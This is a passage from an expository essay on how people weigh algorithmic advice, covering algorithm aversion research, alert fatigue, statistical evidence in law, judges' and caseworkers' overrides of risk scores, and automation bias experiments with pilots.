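The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. In Dietvorst's first experiment, people who had not yet seen the model perform were also more confident in it than in themselves. Logg's participants favoured the algorithm less when the alternative was their own judgement instead of a stranger's. Professional forecasters in national security relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result, but they also discounted advice from humans, so their problem was overconfidence rather than aversion to algorithms. Overconfidence can do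 as much damage as algorithm aversion.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is the largest attempt to explain when each reaction occurs. Xin Qin and colleagues combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They classified 93 kinds of decision by whether people think AI is more capable than humans at the task and whether they think the task calls for individual attention. People preferred AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, only when they thought it more capable and saw no need for individual attention. Otherwise they preferred humans, by 0.50 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person's rating of the AI would be higher than another's rating of the human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) lists fraud detection among the tasks where people favour AI, and therapy, job interviews and medical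 diagnosis among those where they resist it.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the second group down. These are the figures after the removal of eight outliers, with positive numbers favouring AI:

| | Little need for personal treatment | Strong need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

People who prefer a human because they think the AI is worse at the task (bottom row) are not showing algorithm aversion in the strict sense. They may be misinformed, but their preference follows from their belief. The interesting cell is the top right, where people think the AI is better and still want a human.

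The framework predicts averages far better than it predicts single studies. Even in the cell where people favour AI on average, 80% of new results are expected to fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so a new study could easily find mild aversion. The included articles date from 2000 to 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) reviewed 440 results from consumer research, covering 76,142 people, and found a smaller average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that consumers' resistance to AI is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

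### One mark, two labels

Most of these studies record whether people say they prefer an AI or choose to use it, which can be quite different from what they do with a particular piece of its advice. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an algorithm had. The mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four of the five answers correct, for which the fair mark was 8, and others saw work with only one correct, for which it was 2. A checklist showed which answers were right, so working out the fair mark took no special skill.

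When a mark of 5 was too low, teachers corrected it less if they thought an algorithm had given it than if they thought a colleague had. Teachers who were simply averse to algorithms would have corrected the algorithm's mark more. The teachers' own marks ended up an average of 1.59 points from the fair one when they thought the 5 came from an algorithm, and 1.39 points when they thought it came from a colleague. The difference is about 14%, or 22% after adjusting for their characteristics, subject and region. When the mark was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference.

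The same teachers were mildly averse to AI marking when asked directly. On a scale from −5 to 5, they averaged −1.0 for willingness to let an AI mark work and −1.3 for the ethical acceptability of doing so. In practice, however, they corrected an unfairly low mark less when it came from an AI than when it came from a colleague.

It is not clear why the direction of the error mattered. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh mark makes an algorithm look competent, and in their statistical analysis perceived ability accounts for most of the effect. But the teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the human marker in both situations, and they gave these ratings after marking the work. The effect was also modest, and each teacher marked only one exercise. The study is good evidence that teachers who dislike AI marking do not necessarily check AI marks more closely, but it is weaker evidence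 about what the teachers were thinking.

### False alarms

People also reject advice when most of the source's past advice was wrong. Even with a good detector, most alarms can be false if what it detects is rare.

Suppose that 1 in 200 prescriptions in a hospital is dangerous, and that the software catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. As in the mammogram example, safe cases far outnumber dangerous ones, so only about 8% of the alerts are right, with 11 false alarms for every true one. To make half the alerts right without missing more dangerous prescriptions, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to under 0.5%.

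Doctors who see this pattern every day start to dismiss alerts without reading them, which is known as alert fatigue. This seems justified because most dismissals lead to no harm. When one does, the harm may appear weeks later, when a different doctor is seeing the patient.

In practice, doctors often override computerized drug alerts. Poly and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, found that doctors overrode 53% of 157,483 alerts. Reviewers checked a sample of these overrides and judged about half of them appropriate, so a high override rate alone is not enough to tell whether doctors are careless or the alerts are bad.

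Alert fatigue doesn't fit the definition of algorithm aversion, because doctors would also soon ignore a pharmacist who phoned with eleven needless warnings for every useful one. Ignoring the software can even be the right policy. By the threshold formula, an alert that is right 8% of the time is worth checking only if a missed danger is more than about 11 times as bad as a wasted check. That is obviously true of a fatal drug interaction, but probably not of a duplicate order for a mild painkiller. When the software shows the same pop-up for both, the doctor has to tell them apart under time pressure.

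### The argument from the single case

A patient may also object to a model that raises few false alarms. She may accept that it is accurate on average and still think that it cannot be accurate about her.

In one experiment from *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis and 26% when a computer would, although the students read that both had been equally accurate in the past. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more different from others. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when participants were deciding for someone else, and when the AI only supported a doctor who made the decision. Longoni and colleagues call the underlying worry "uniqueness neglect".

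Dietvorst's participants similarly thought that humans were better than the model at treating each student individually, but not when the cases were American states. Dietvorst and colleagues note that Grove and Meehl had already heard this complaint about individual treatment from opponents of formulas in the 1990s.

Feeling unique is not evidence that a model will go wrong. But the worry also has a serious philosophical version, which goes roughly like this:

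1. The estimate is the rate at which something happened in a group of people who share certain recorded features.
2. This person belongs to many such groups, and the rates in them differ.
3. Nothing in the data makes one of these groups the right one.
4. So the number is not about this person, and nobody should decide her case by it.

The first premise is true, or nearly so. A model may pool data from many groups instead of counting outcomes in one, but the evidence for its predictions still comes from what happened to other people.

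The second premise is also true. It describes the reference class problem, which the blood-test figures for ovarian cancer illustrated. The English logician John Venn gave another example in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. These two rates do not determine what an Englishman with tuberculosis should expect. If each group has 1,000 people and 50 belong to both, those 50 could all be among the 900 Englishmen whom the island harms or all be among the 900 tuberculosis patients whom it helps, and both rates would still hold.

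Premise three goes too far, because some groups are better guides than others. Data on Englishmen with tuberculosis would answer Venn's question much better than data on Englishmen in general, while data on Englishmen born on a Tuesday would add nothing. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. This excludes many bad choices but doesn't always leave a single good one, because two narrow groups can overlap, as Venn's do, and each added feature leaves fewer past cases to count. The remaining choices can greatly affect an individual's estimate, as with the tumour models described earlier, which agreed closely on how to rank patients but gave a single patient very different risks.

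Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Dawes, Faust and Meehl gave the standard reply in 1989. Someone who has to play Russian roulette once, and can choose between a revolver with one bullet and a revolver with five, would not call the choice arbitrary just because the event is unique. No frequency describes what that one shot will do, but the frequency is still the best reason to pick the revolver with one bullet.

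Someone who rejects a statistical prediction still has to base the decision on something. A doctor who says "I go by the patient in front of me" is relying on her memory of earlier patients who seemed similar. She too is generalising from a reference class, but she hasn't said which one, and nobody, including her, can count the cases in it. Her intuition may draw on signs missing from the model's data, such as a patient's colour or the way he walks. This is a real advantage if she has had the chance to learn what those signs predict.

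The same goes for broken-leg cases. The name comes from an example of Meehl's, in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. The observer is right to overrule the formula because of another generalisation, that people with newly broken legs stay at home, which predicts his behaviour far better than anything in the formula. Most of the details that make a person feel a case is special are much weaker evidence than a broken leg.

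The argument still gives a reason not to treat risk figures as precise. A risk of 9% can be the best available guide to a woman's decision even though other, equally sensible choices of group would have given 6% or 14%. If all three figures fall on the same side of her decision threshold, the choice of group makes no practical difference, but if they don't, she has good reason to ask for another test.

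### Accurate but unfair

People who object to being treated as a statistic sometimes mean that it would be wrong to decide their case by a statistic even if the statistic were accurate. Legal philosophers have tested this idea with cases of purely statistical evidence, which gives the rate in a group and nothing more about the individual.

L. Jonathan Cohen described the best known of these in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. The organisers sue one spectator, picked at random, for the price of a ticket. The probability that he did not pay is 50.1%, and a civil claim needs only to be more likely true than false. Hardly anyone thinks he should have to pay. Laurence Tribe discussed a related example in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971). A bus injures someone at night, and the only evidence of whose bus it was is that one company runs four-fifths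 of the buses in town.

Nobody in these stories disputes the figure, and the verdict people reject is the one more likely to be correct. If 100 such accidents came to court, holding the blue bus company liable every time would produce 20 wrong verdicts, compared with 80 if the court let it off every time. A court that refuses to act on market share is therefore accepting more errors for the sake of something other than accuracy.

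In *Naked Statistical Evidence of Liability* (1992), Gary Wells confirmed that ordinary people make this distinction. He told some participants the company's share of the traffic and gave others the testimony of a witness who was right 80% of the time. Both groups put the probability that the company's bus was responsible at about 80%, but those given the testimony were far more willing to hold the company liable.

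Philosophers disagree about what the witness adds. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson argues that it is a causal link. The witness says the bus was blue because a blue bus was there, while the company's market share would be the same whoever hit the victim. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher stress incentives in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). If the court fines rodeo spectators based on attendance figures, a spectator who buys a ticket is as likely to be fined as one who climbs the fence, so the law gives him no reason to buy a ticket.

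On these accounts, some uses of statistics are acceptable. A DNA match is probabilistic, but the sample matches because the culprit left it there. A positive mammogram is similar, since a tumour can cause it. A score that predicts reoffending from a man's age and earlier arrests looks more like the bus company's market share, because the score would be the same today whether or not he later commits another crime.

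But no evidence can be caused by an event that has not happened yet. A judge who feels that the same defendant is dangerous is also relying on what other people did, and would feel the same even if the defendant never went on to reoffend. If it is unfair to lock someone up because people like him often reoffend, replacing the score with the judge's intuition only hides the unfairness. The objection therefore applies to detention based on any prediction, whether it comes from a judge or a score. It has much less force in medicine, where a risk figure is meant to help the patient and nobody is assigning blame.

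Most people still see the human decision as fairer. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), which asked 7,651 participants about decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration, starts from the finding that people perceive machine adjudication as less fair than human judging. This may be partly because they believe a human judge will notice what is unusual about a case, a claim about accuracy that researchers can test. They may also want a hearing from someone who can answer for the decision, a wish that accuracy figures don't address.

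The Greek teachers made both complaints. Some doubted that AI could mark humanities essays as well as it marks science. More asked how it would treat a child who had missed lessons through illness, or a girl whose family would marry her off at 12 if she had to repeat a year. Goulas and colleagues classified three in four of the reservations as moral and one in four as technical. A better model might satisfy the teachers who doubted its marking of essays, but not the teacher who was worried about the girl, because that teacher already knew what mark her work deserved.

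## Overriding the machine in courts, hiring and child protection

An override is a decision that departs from a machine's recommendation. Meehl's example of the man with the broken leg is the standard argument for allowing overrides. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) adds a second reason, that the recorded data may be wrong. In both cases the person has relevant information that the model lacks, but must also be able to tell when it is strong enough to outweigh the prediction.

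The more accurate the tool, the stronger the evidence needed to justify overriding it. Suppose a tool recommends one of two actions and is right in 80% of cases, and the two possible errors are equally bad. Overrides made at random would be right 20% of the time, but overrides improve the results only if more than half of them are right. The odds that the tool is wrong therefore have to rise from 1:4 to better than 1:1, so whatever prompts an override must be more than four times as likely to appear in a case the tool gets wrong as in a case it gets right. If the tool is right 90% of the time, it must be more than nine times as likely.

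A broken leg easily passes this test, but much of what a judge notices in court probably doesn't. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) distinguish facts about a defendant that are missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo, from noise, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's tiredness. A judge who overrides a score may be responding to either.

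### Outcomes that nobody sees

Overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody learns what the other choice would have led to. A court finds out whether a released defendant returns for trial, but not whether a jailed one would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score and a judge releases 70 of them, of whom 14, or 20%, miss a court date or are arrested again. A researcher wants to estimate how many would have done so if the judge had followed the score and released all 100. If she assumes the other 30 would have behaved like the 70, she predicts 20. But the judge may have jailed those 30 because of something the score left out. If 15 of them would have missed a court date or been arrested again, the total would be 29, and her assumption would make following the score look safer than it is.

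One of several ways around the problem is to compare judges in courts that assign cases more or less at random, so that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose that among low-scoring defendants, strict judges release 70 of every 100 and 7 offend, while lenient judges release 90 and 12 offend. The 20 extra releases lead to 5 more offenders, so at that rate releasing the last 10 as well would bring the total to 14 or 15. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) extrapolate in this way to estimate how many defendants would have offended if a court had released everyone below a given score.

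Another solution is to randomise whether the judge sees the score. Call the number of people in a group who would offend if released T. The judge's wrong decisions are the misses (people released who then offend) plus the needless detentions. The needless detentions are all the detentions minus the offenders among them, and those offenders number T minus the misses. So

wrong decisions = 2 × misses + detentions − T

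T is unknown, but if the researcher randomly chooses which cases come with a score, T is about the same in two groups of equal size and cancels out when the researcher subtracts one group's errors from the other's. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that researchers can use such a trial to find out whether a score reduces a judge's errors, though not how many errors the judge makes.

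Even complete data on outcomes would not settle whether an override was a mistake, because the person who overrode the tool may have had a goal that the tool does not measure. A criminal sentence, for instance, is meant to punish and deter as well as to keep the offender from reoffending. Bail is easier to study than sentencing because the law often limits what a bail judge may consider.

### Judges and managers who add error

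In the best-known bail study, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi) trained an algorithm on past cases and compared its predictions with the decisions of judges who had never seen it, so the study did not examine overrides. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Strict judges jailed extra defendants from every level of risk, not just the riskiest. In simulations, the algorithm could cut crime, which the researchers measured mainly as failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7%, or the jail population by up to 41.9%.

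The judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A model that imitated the judges' decisions also did better than the judges, as Goldberg's models of clinicians did better than the clinicians.

Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about the judges' goals, and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's was clearly better where they made such mistakes, but whether it was better to replace every decision depended on how one weighs jail against crime.

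Angelova and colleagues studied overrides by judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, the data run from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

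The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. A judge who overrode the algorithm only to release more people would do exactly as well as it did, so any difference reflects skill at picking whom to release. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges made overrides that were no better than random ones. The version of the paper in the *Review of Economic Studies* reports the same shares.

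As far as the recorded data show, the better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and in similar cases. The two groups had similar politics and years of experience, although fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement. To find out whether the better judges were using information that the algorithm lacked, the researchers built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the recorded data alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, which suggests that they knew something useful that was missing from the data. The weaker judges did worse than their model, so whatever they added to the recorded data was mostly noise.

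Some of that noise can be identified. The weaker judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little on aggravating factors, which predict a lot. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released fewer unrelated defendants in the following work periods. In a survey, they gave more importance to race and other demographic factors, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

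The study covers only 62 judges, and the better group is about six people, so it would be unwise to draw a profile of a good judge from them. The finding that most overrides in this court made predictions worse is much firmer. It held when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only new violent crimes.

Hiring managers appear to make the same mistake. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who went against the test more often made worse hires on average. Comparing whole groups of hires doesn't require guessing how rejected applicants would have performed. Managers who often override the test might also differ in other ways, such as running branches where people don't want to stay. But if their exceptions had mostly been broken-leg cases, their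 hires should have been better than other managers'.

### Aims that the tool does not measure

Virginia judges have had a risk score for some sentencing decisions since 2003. The legislature wanted to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, and the tool recommends some of them for an alternative punishment. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges often departed from its recommendations, and that the offender's age, marital status, employment and race predicted when they did.

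Age is the clearest example of a conflict between aims. Young people reoffend more often, so a tool that predicts reoffending gives them high scores. But many people also think that the young are less to blame and deserve another chance. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to such tools, reports that young people in Virginia would have received longer sentences if judges had followed the instrument, and that judges prevented some of this by departing from it. A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old may fully accept that he is more likely to reoffend than a man of 50, yet her override would look like an error in a study of prediction.

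But not every departure from the advice reflects a respectable aim. Judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than the advice implied, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think may result from bias against members of another group. Leniency towards people with jobs is harder to interpret, since a judge might think they are less likely to reoffend or might not want them to lose their work.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations to keep people out of prison. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. The simulation assumed that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score, which can make a score look safer than it is, so the increase in reoffending might have been larger. The tool's influence on sentences also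 declined over the years, which suggests that judges were not gradually handing their decisions over to it.

Judges may also want to protect themselves from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that judges expected less blame for mistakes because they could point to the recommendation if a released defendant committed a crime. In Kentucky, however, judges ignored lenient advice more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and *Ghosting the Machine* reports that the state's tool did not increase releases overall.

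Elections have the opposite effect to lenient advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a competitive partisan election, bail judges facing the vote became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Counting overrides would have made these judges look more willing to trust the algorithm, but they were probably thinking about voters.

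### A strict score and a lenient judge

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether a judge at a bail hearing saw the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used set of risk scores based on age and criminal history. A formula combined the scores with the county's tolerance for misconduct and recommended either cash bail or a "signature bond", which releases people on their promise to return. The table compares the judge's decisions with these recommendations, using figures from Ben-Michael and colleagues.

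| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

When the judge saw the score, agreement with the recommendations rose by about 6 percentage points, but the judge's error rate did not change. The judge did not become noticeably harsher or more lenient either, imposing cash bail in 25% of cases without the score and 26% with it. If the court had followed the recommendations automatically, it would have made more errors than the judge did, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also suggested that the recommendations were harsher than necessary.

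This result can be consistent with the finding from the mid-Atlantic city that most judges did worse than the algorithm, because the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they compared only how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants. The Dane County error rate also depends on where the recommendation sets its threshold. It treats a needless demand for cash as being as bad as a missed offence, and with that weighting, demanding cash makes sense only when the risk of misconduct is above 50%. Since the main kinds of misconduct occurred in only about 30% of cases, a strict recommendation would do badly on this measure even if the scores behind it ranked people well. The judge's lenient overrides may therefore have corrected the county's threshold more than they corrected the score.

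The trial also involved a single judge, who saw the score in some cases and not in others. If the judge learned from the score and applied the lesson to cases without it, the trial would understate the score's effect. The researchers tested for this and found no sign of it, but Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, note that the test may have been too weak to detect it. Only 51 of the 274 decision-aid trials they reviewed accounted for how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

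### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see what staff do when a score is wrong. Hotline workers there decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, software showed them a score from 1 to 20 based on the family's records. They needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate reports about the highest-risk children. The county later discovered that the software had been reading parts of the records as zero, so some families' scores were wrong.

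In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. The tool had clearly influenced decisions. Among cases that should have needed a supervisor's approval to drop, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterward. But the workers' decisions fitted the recalculated scores better than the displayed ones. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest.

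The results of the investigations also suggest that the workers had chosen well. Among investigated families in the same range of scores, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This evidence is incomplete because nobody visited the families that workers screened out, and the agency itself decided whether to open a case.

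Workers did less to correct scores that were too high. They investigated families with these scores less often only in the top range, where families are marked for near-automatic investigation. There, they investigated 57% of the wrongly marked families, compared with 66% of all marked families.

The workers could have reached sensible decisions without noticing that a score was wrong, simply by giving it limited weight. They heard the call and could look up the family's true history, as they had done before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who had never worked without the tool would do as well. Most of the scores were also close to correct, so the study shows more about resistance to moderate errors than to large ones.

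### Better choices without following the score

The strongest evidence that discretion can help comes from a randomised trial in a Colorado county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 children reported by callers between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate. For a random half of families, they could see a score from 1 to 20 that reflected the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The teams recorded consulting the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

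Grimon and Mills largely avoided the selective labels problem by using hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower in that group. The evidence for both effects is fairly thin. The p-values were 0.068 for injuries and 0.046 for the index, and the researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance but not this way of combining them.

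The workers achieved this by choosing different children to investigate, not by following the score. They investigated about 30% of children whether or not they saw the score, and seeing it did not lead them to investigate more of the children with high scores. Among children they did not investigate, later harm was lower when the team had seen the score, which suggests that they were leaving out fewer children in danger. Among those they did investigate, the share found to have injuries rose from 6% to about 11%.

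A high score is not always a good reason to investigate. The tool predicts removal from home, while workers want to know whether a visit would help. In the previous year, investigators had already visited 30% of the children with the highest score, so another visit might have added little. State law also requires workers to investigate some allegations regardless of the family's history, and bars them from investigating allegations that would not amount to abuse or neglect. An audit that counted every departure from the score as an error would have overlooked these reasons for departing from it.

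Grimon and Mills estimated how the score would have done alone by simulating a rule that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the rule's favour, that cancelling an investigation would never harm a child. Even so, children did no better under the rule than with workers who could see the score, at least for realistic estimates of how much an investigation helps. The difference was not statistically significant, so the simulation is better evidence against automating these decisions than it is that workers do much better than the rule.

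The results on inequality are weaker. The gap in harm between poorer and richer children seemed to shrink, as did the gaps by race, ethnicity and sex, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Earlier drafts had reported a highly significant combined result, which was caused by a software error. Low-scoring Black children became much less likely to face an investigation, but the whole sample included only 170 Black children.

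The tool may have made sensible overrides easier because it used the family's history but nothing from the current call, and the workers knew this. If a caller described a fresh burn on a child with no history, the team could be sure the score did not reflect the burn. Grimon and Mills argue that giving a model more data is not always better when people make the final decision. A model that also used the call might predict more accurately, but the team would find it harder to tell which of their worries the score already included.

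## Automation bias: what it is and what causes it

People with automation bias rely on a decision aid's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence themselves, so they adopt its errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied the problem in pilots, described it in 1998 as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning a mental shortcut that people take instead of looking carefully. The hotline workers in Allegheny County often avoided this bias by keeping to their own view of the family when a score was wrong.

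The bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice from an aid, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. An error of omission is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. A writer using a spell-checker may make the first kind by accepting a wrong correction, and the second by overlooking "form" where she meant "from" because no red line appeared under it.

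### What it is not

Automation complacency is poor monitoring of a system that someone assumes is working. Researchers usually measure it by comparing how many malfunctions people notice when a machine runs a task with how many they notice when they run it by hand. A complacent operator may not have received any advice. In 1985 a China Airlines jet lost power in one engine, and the autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, which hid the problem from the crew. When they switched the autopilot off, the plane rolled and fell steeply. Complacency can cause errors of omission, so it overlaps with automation bias. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey treat the two as different results of the same failure of attention.

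Anchoring is the tendency of a number to pull later estimates towards it, whatever its source. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45% when it had stopped at 65. A wrong risk score could have the same effect on a doctor even if she knew it was meaningless. The Greek teachers, for instance, gave marks well away from the fair one even when they thought the wrong mark had come from a colleague. Their error was 0.2 points larger when they thought it had come from an algorithm, and only this difference can be due to their belief that a machine had given the mark.

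People can also simply be misinformed. If a driver's satnav sends her at night towards a bridge that has just collapsed, and nothing else could have warned her, she has made no error of judgement. But if she drives past a "road closed" sign because the satnav shows a clear road, she has relied on the satnav instead of evidence she could see.

### Experiments in simulated cockpits

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an aid with people who did not. Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator through eight trials of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred, and had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. There were 100 such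 events.

Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It gave the right instruction for 88 events, stayed silent for 6 and gave a wrong instruction for 6. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them the gauges and map were always accurate. The table shows the average number of events each group handled correctly.

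| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. The students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Skitka and colleagues concluded that the unaided students had done better. That is true of the 12 events on which the aid failed, but the students with the aid scored five points more over the whole session.

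The "about 6" in the unaided column is inferred from the totals. It is probably a result of the scoring, since students without an aid cannot follow its wrong instructions. If so, the totals overstate how well the unaided students did, and the aid helped by more than five points.

Trained pilots also make these errors. Parasuraman and Manzey describe a simulator experiment in which every pilot who received a false warning and an instruction to shut off an engine shut it off. In interviews, the same pilots said they would only reduce an engine's power to idle after such a warning, not shut it down. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions afterwards were also likely to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. Pilots' own accounts are therefore poor evidence of whether they checked the warning.

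*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) showed that people monitor an automated aid less well when its reliability never changes. Forty people flew a simulator for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed constant, either low or high, for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant system were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people whose system varied.

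### Why people stop checking

The usual explanations for automation bias are that people want to save effort, think the machine is better than they are, feel it shares the responsibility, or are too busy to check.

Workload is the cause with the clearest evidence. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people whose only task was to watch for malfunctions detected them very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. People therefore seem to monitor badly when something else needs their attention. A systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, *Automation bias* (2012), also lists high workload, complex tasks and the wish to save time among the conditions that make people rely too much on aids.

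*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent test of effort-saving as a cause of automation bias. In the study, 2,784 online workers checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten figures, which the researchers had prepared by hand but presented as extracted by an AI. Half the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect.

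As expected, workers rejected fewer suggestions when rejecting one took more effort. But they rejected fewer correct suggestions as well as fewer wrong ones, so their accuracy did not suffer. It was 68% when they had to type the figure and 66% when they did not, and the gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences between workers. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers also made no clear difference. This may be because the bonus was only £0.75, or because most workers were already trying and the task was hard.

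The idea that people defer because they overrate machines has mixed support. Among the roughly 1,200 workers who had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, those more favourable to AI accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Among Skitka's students, too, those who thought the aid made them more accurate followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of .59. But the students as a group underrated the aid, estimating that about 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were. They followed wrong instructions even though all of them remembered that the gauges on the same screen were accurate.

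Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map also followed more wrong instructions, with a correlation of .66. They answered the questions about responsibility after the task, however, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found no significant difference between people working alone and pairs. A partner could have helped to catch errors, but could also have made people more careless if sharing responsibility with a machine already has that effect. On average, crews missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions.

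A more direct test is to make people accountable for their decisions. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be held accountable, but this did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful to begin with. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did reduce errors among students by making them accountable for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. Responsibility therefore probably reduces errors, but reminding professionals of responsibilities they already have may have little effect.

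Parasuraman and Manzey's model connects these causes through attention. The aid's reliability, people's workload and their attitudes all affect how much attention they give to the evidence behind the aid's output. If they pay less attention and nothing goes wrong, they learn that checking is unnecessary and check even less next time, which is called learned carelessness. Noticing a failure reduces their trust, which then recovers slowly. The model can explain why Parasuraman and colleagues found better monitoring when reliability varied, since changing reliability gives people less chance to settle into a routine.

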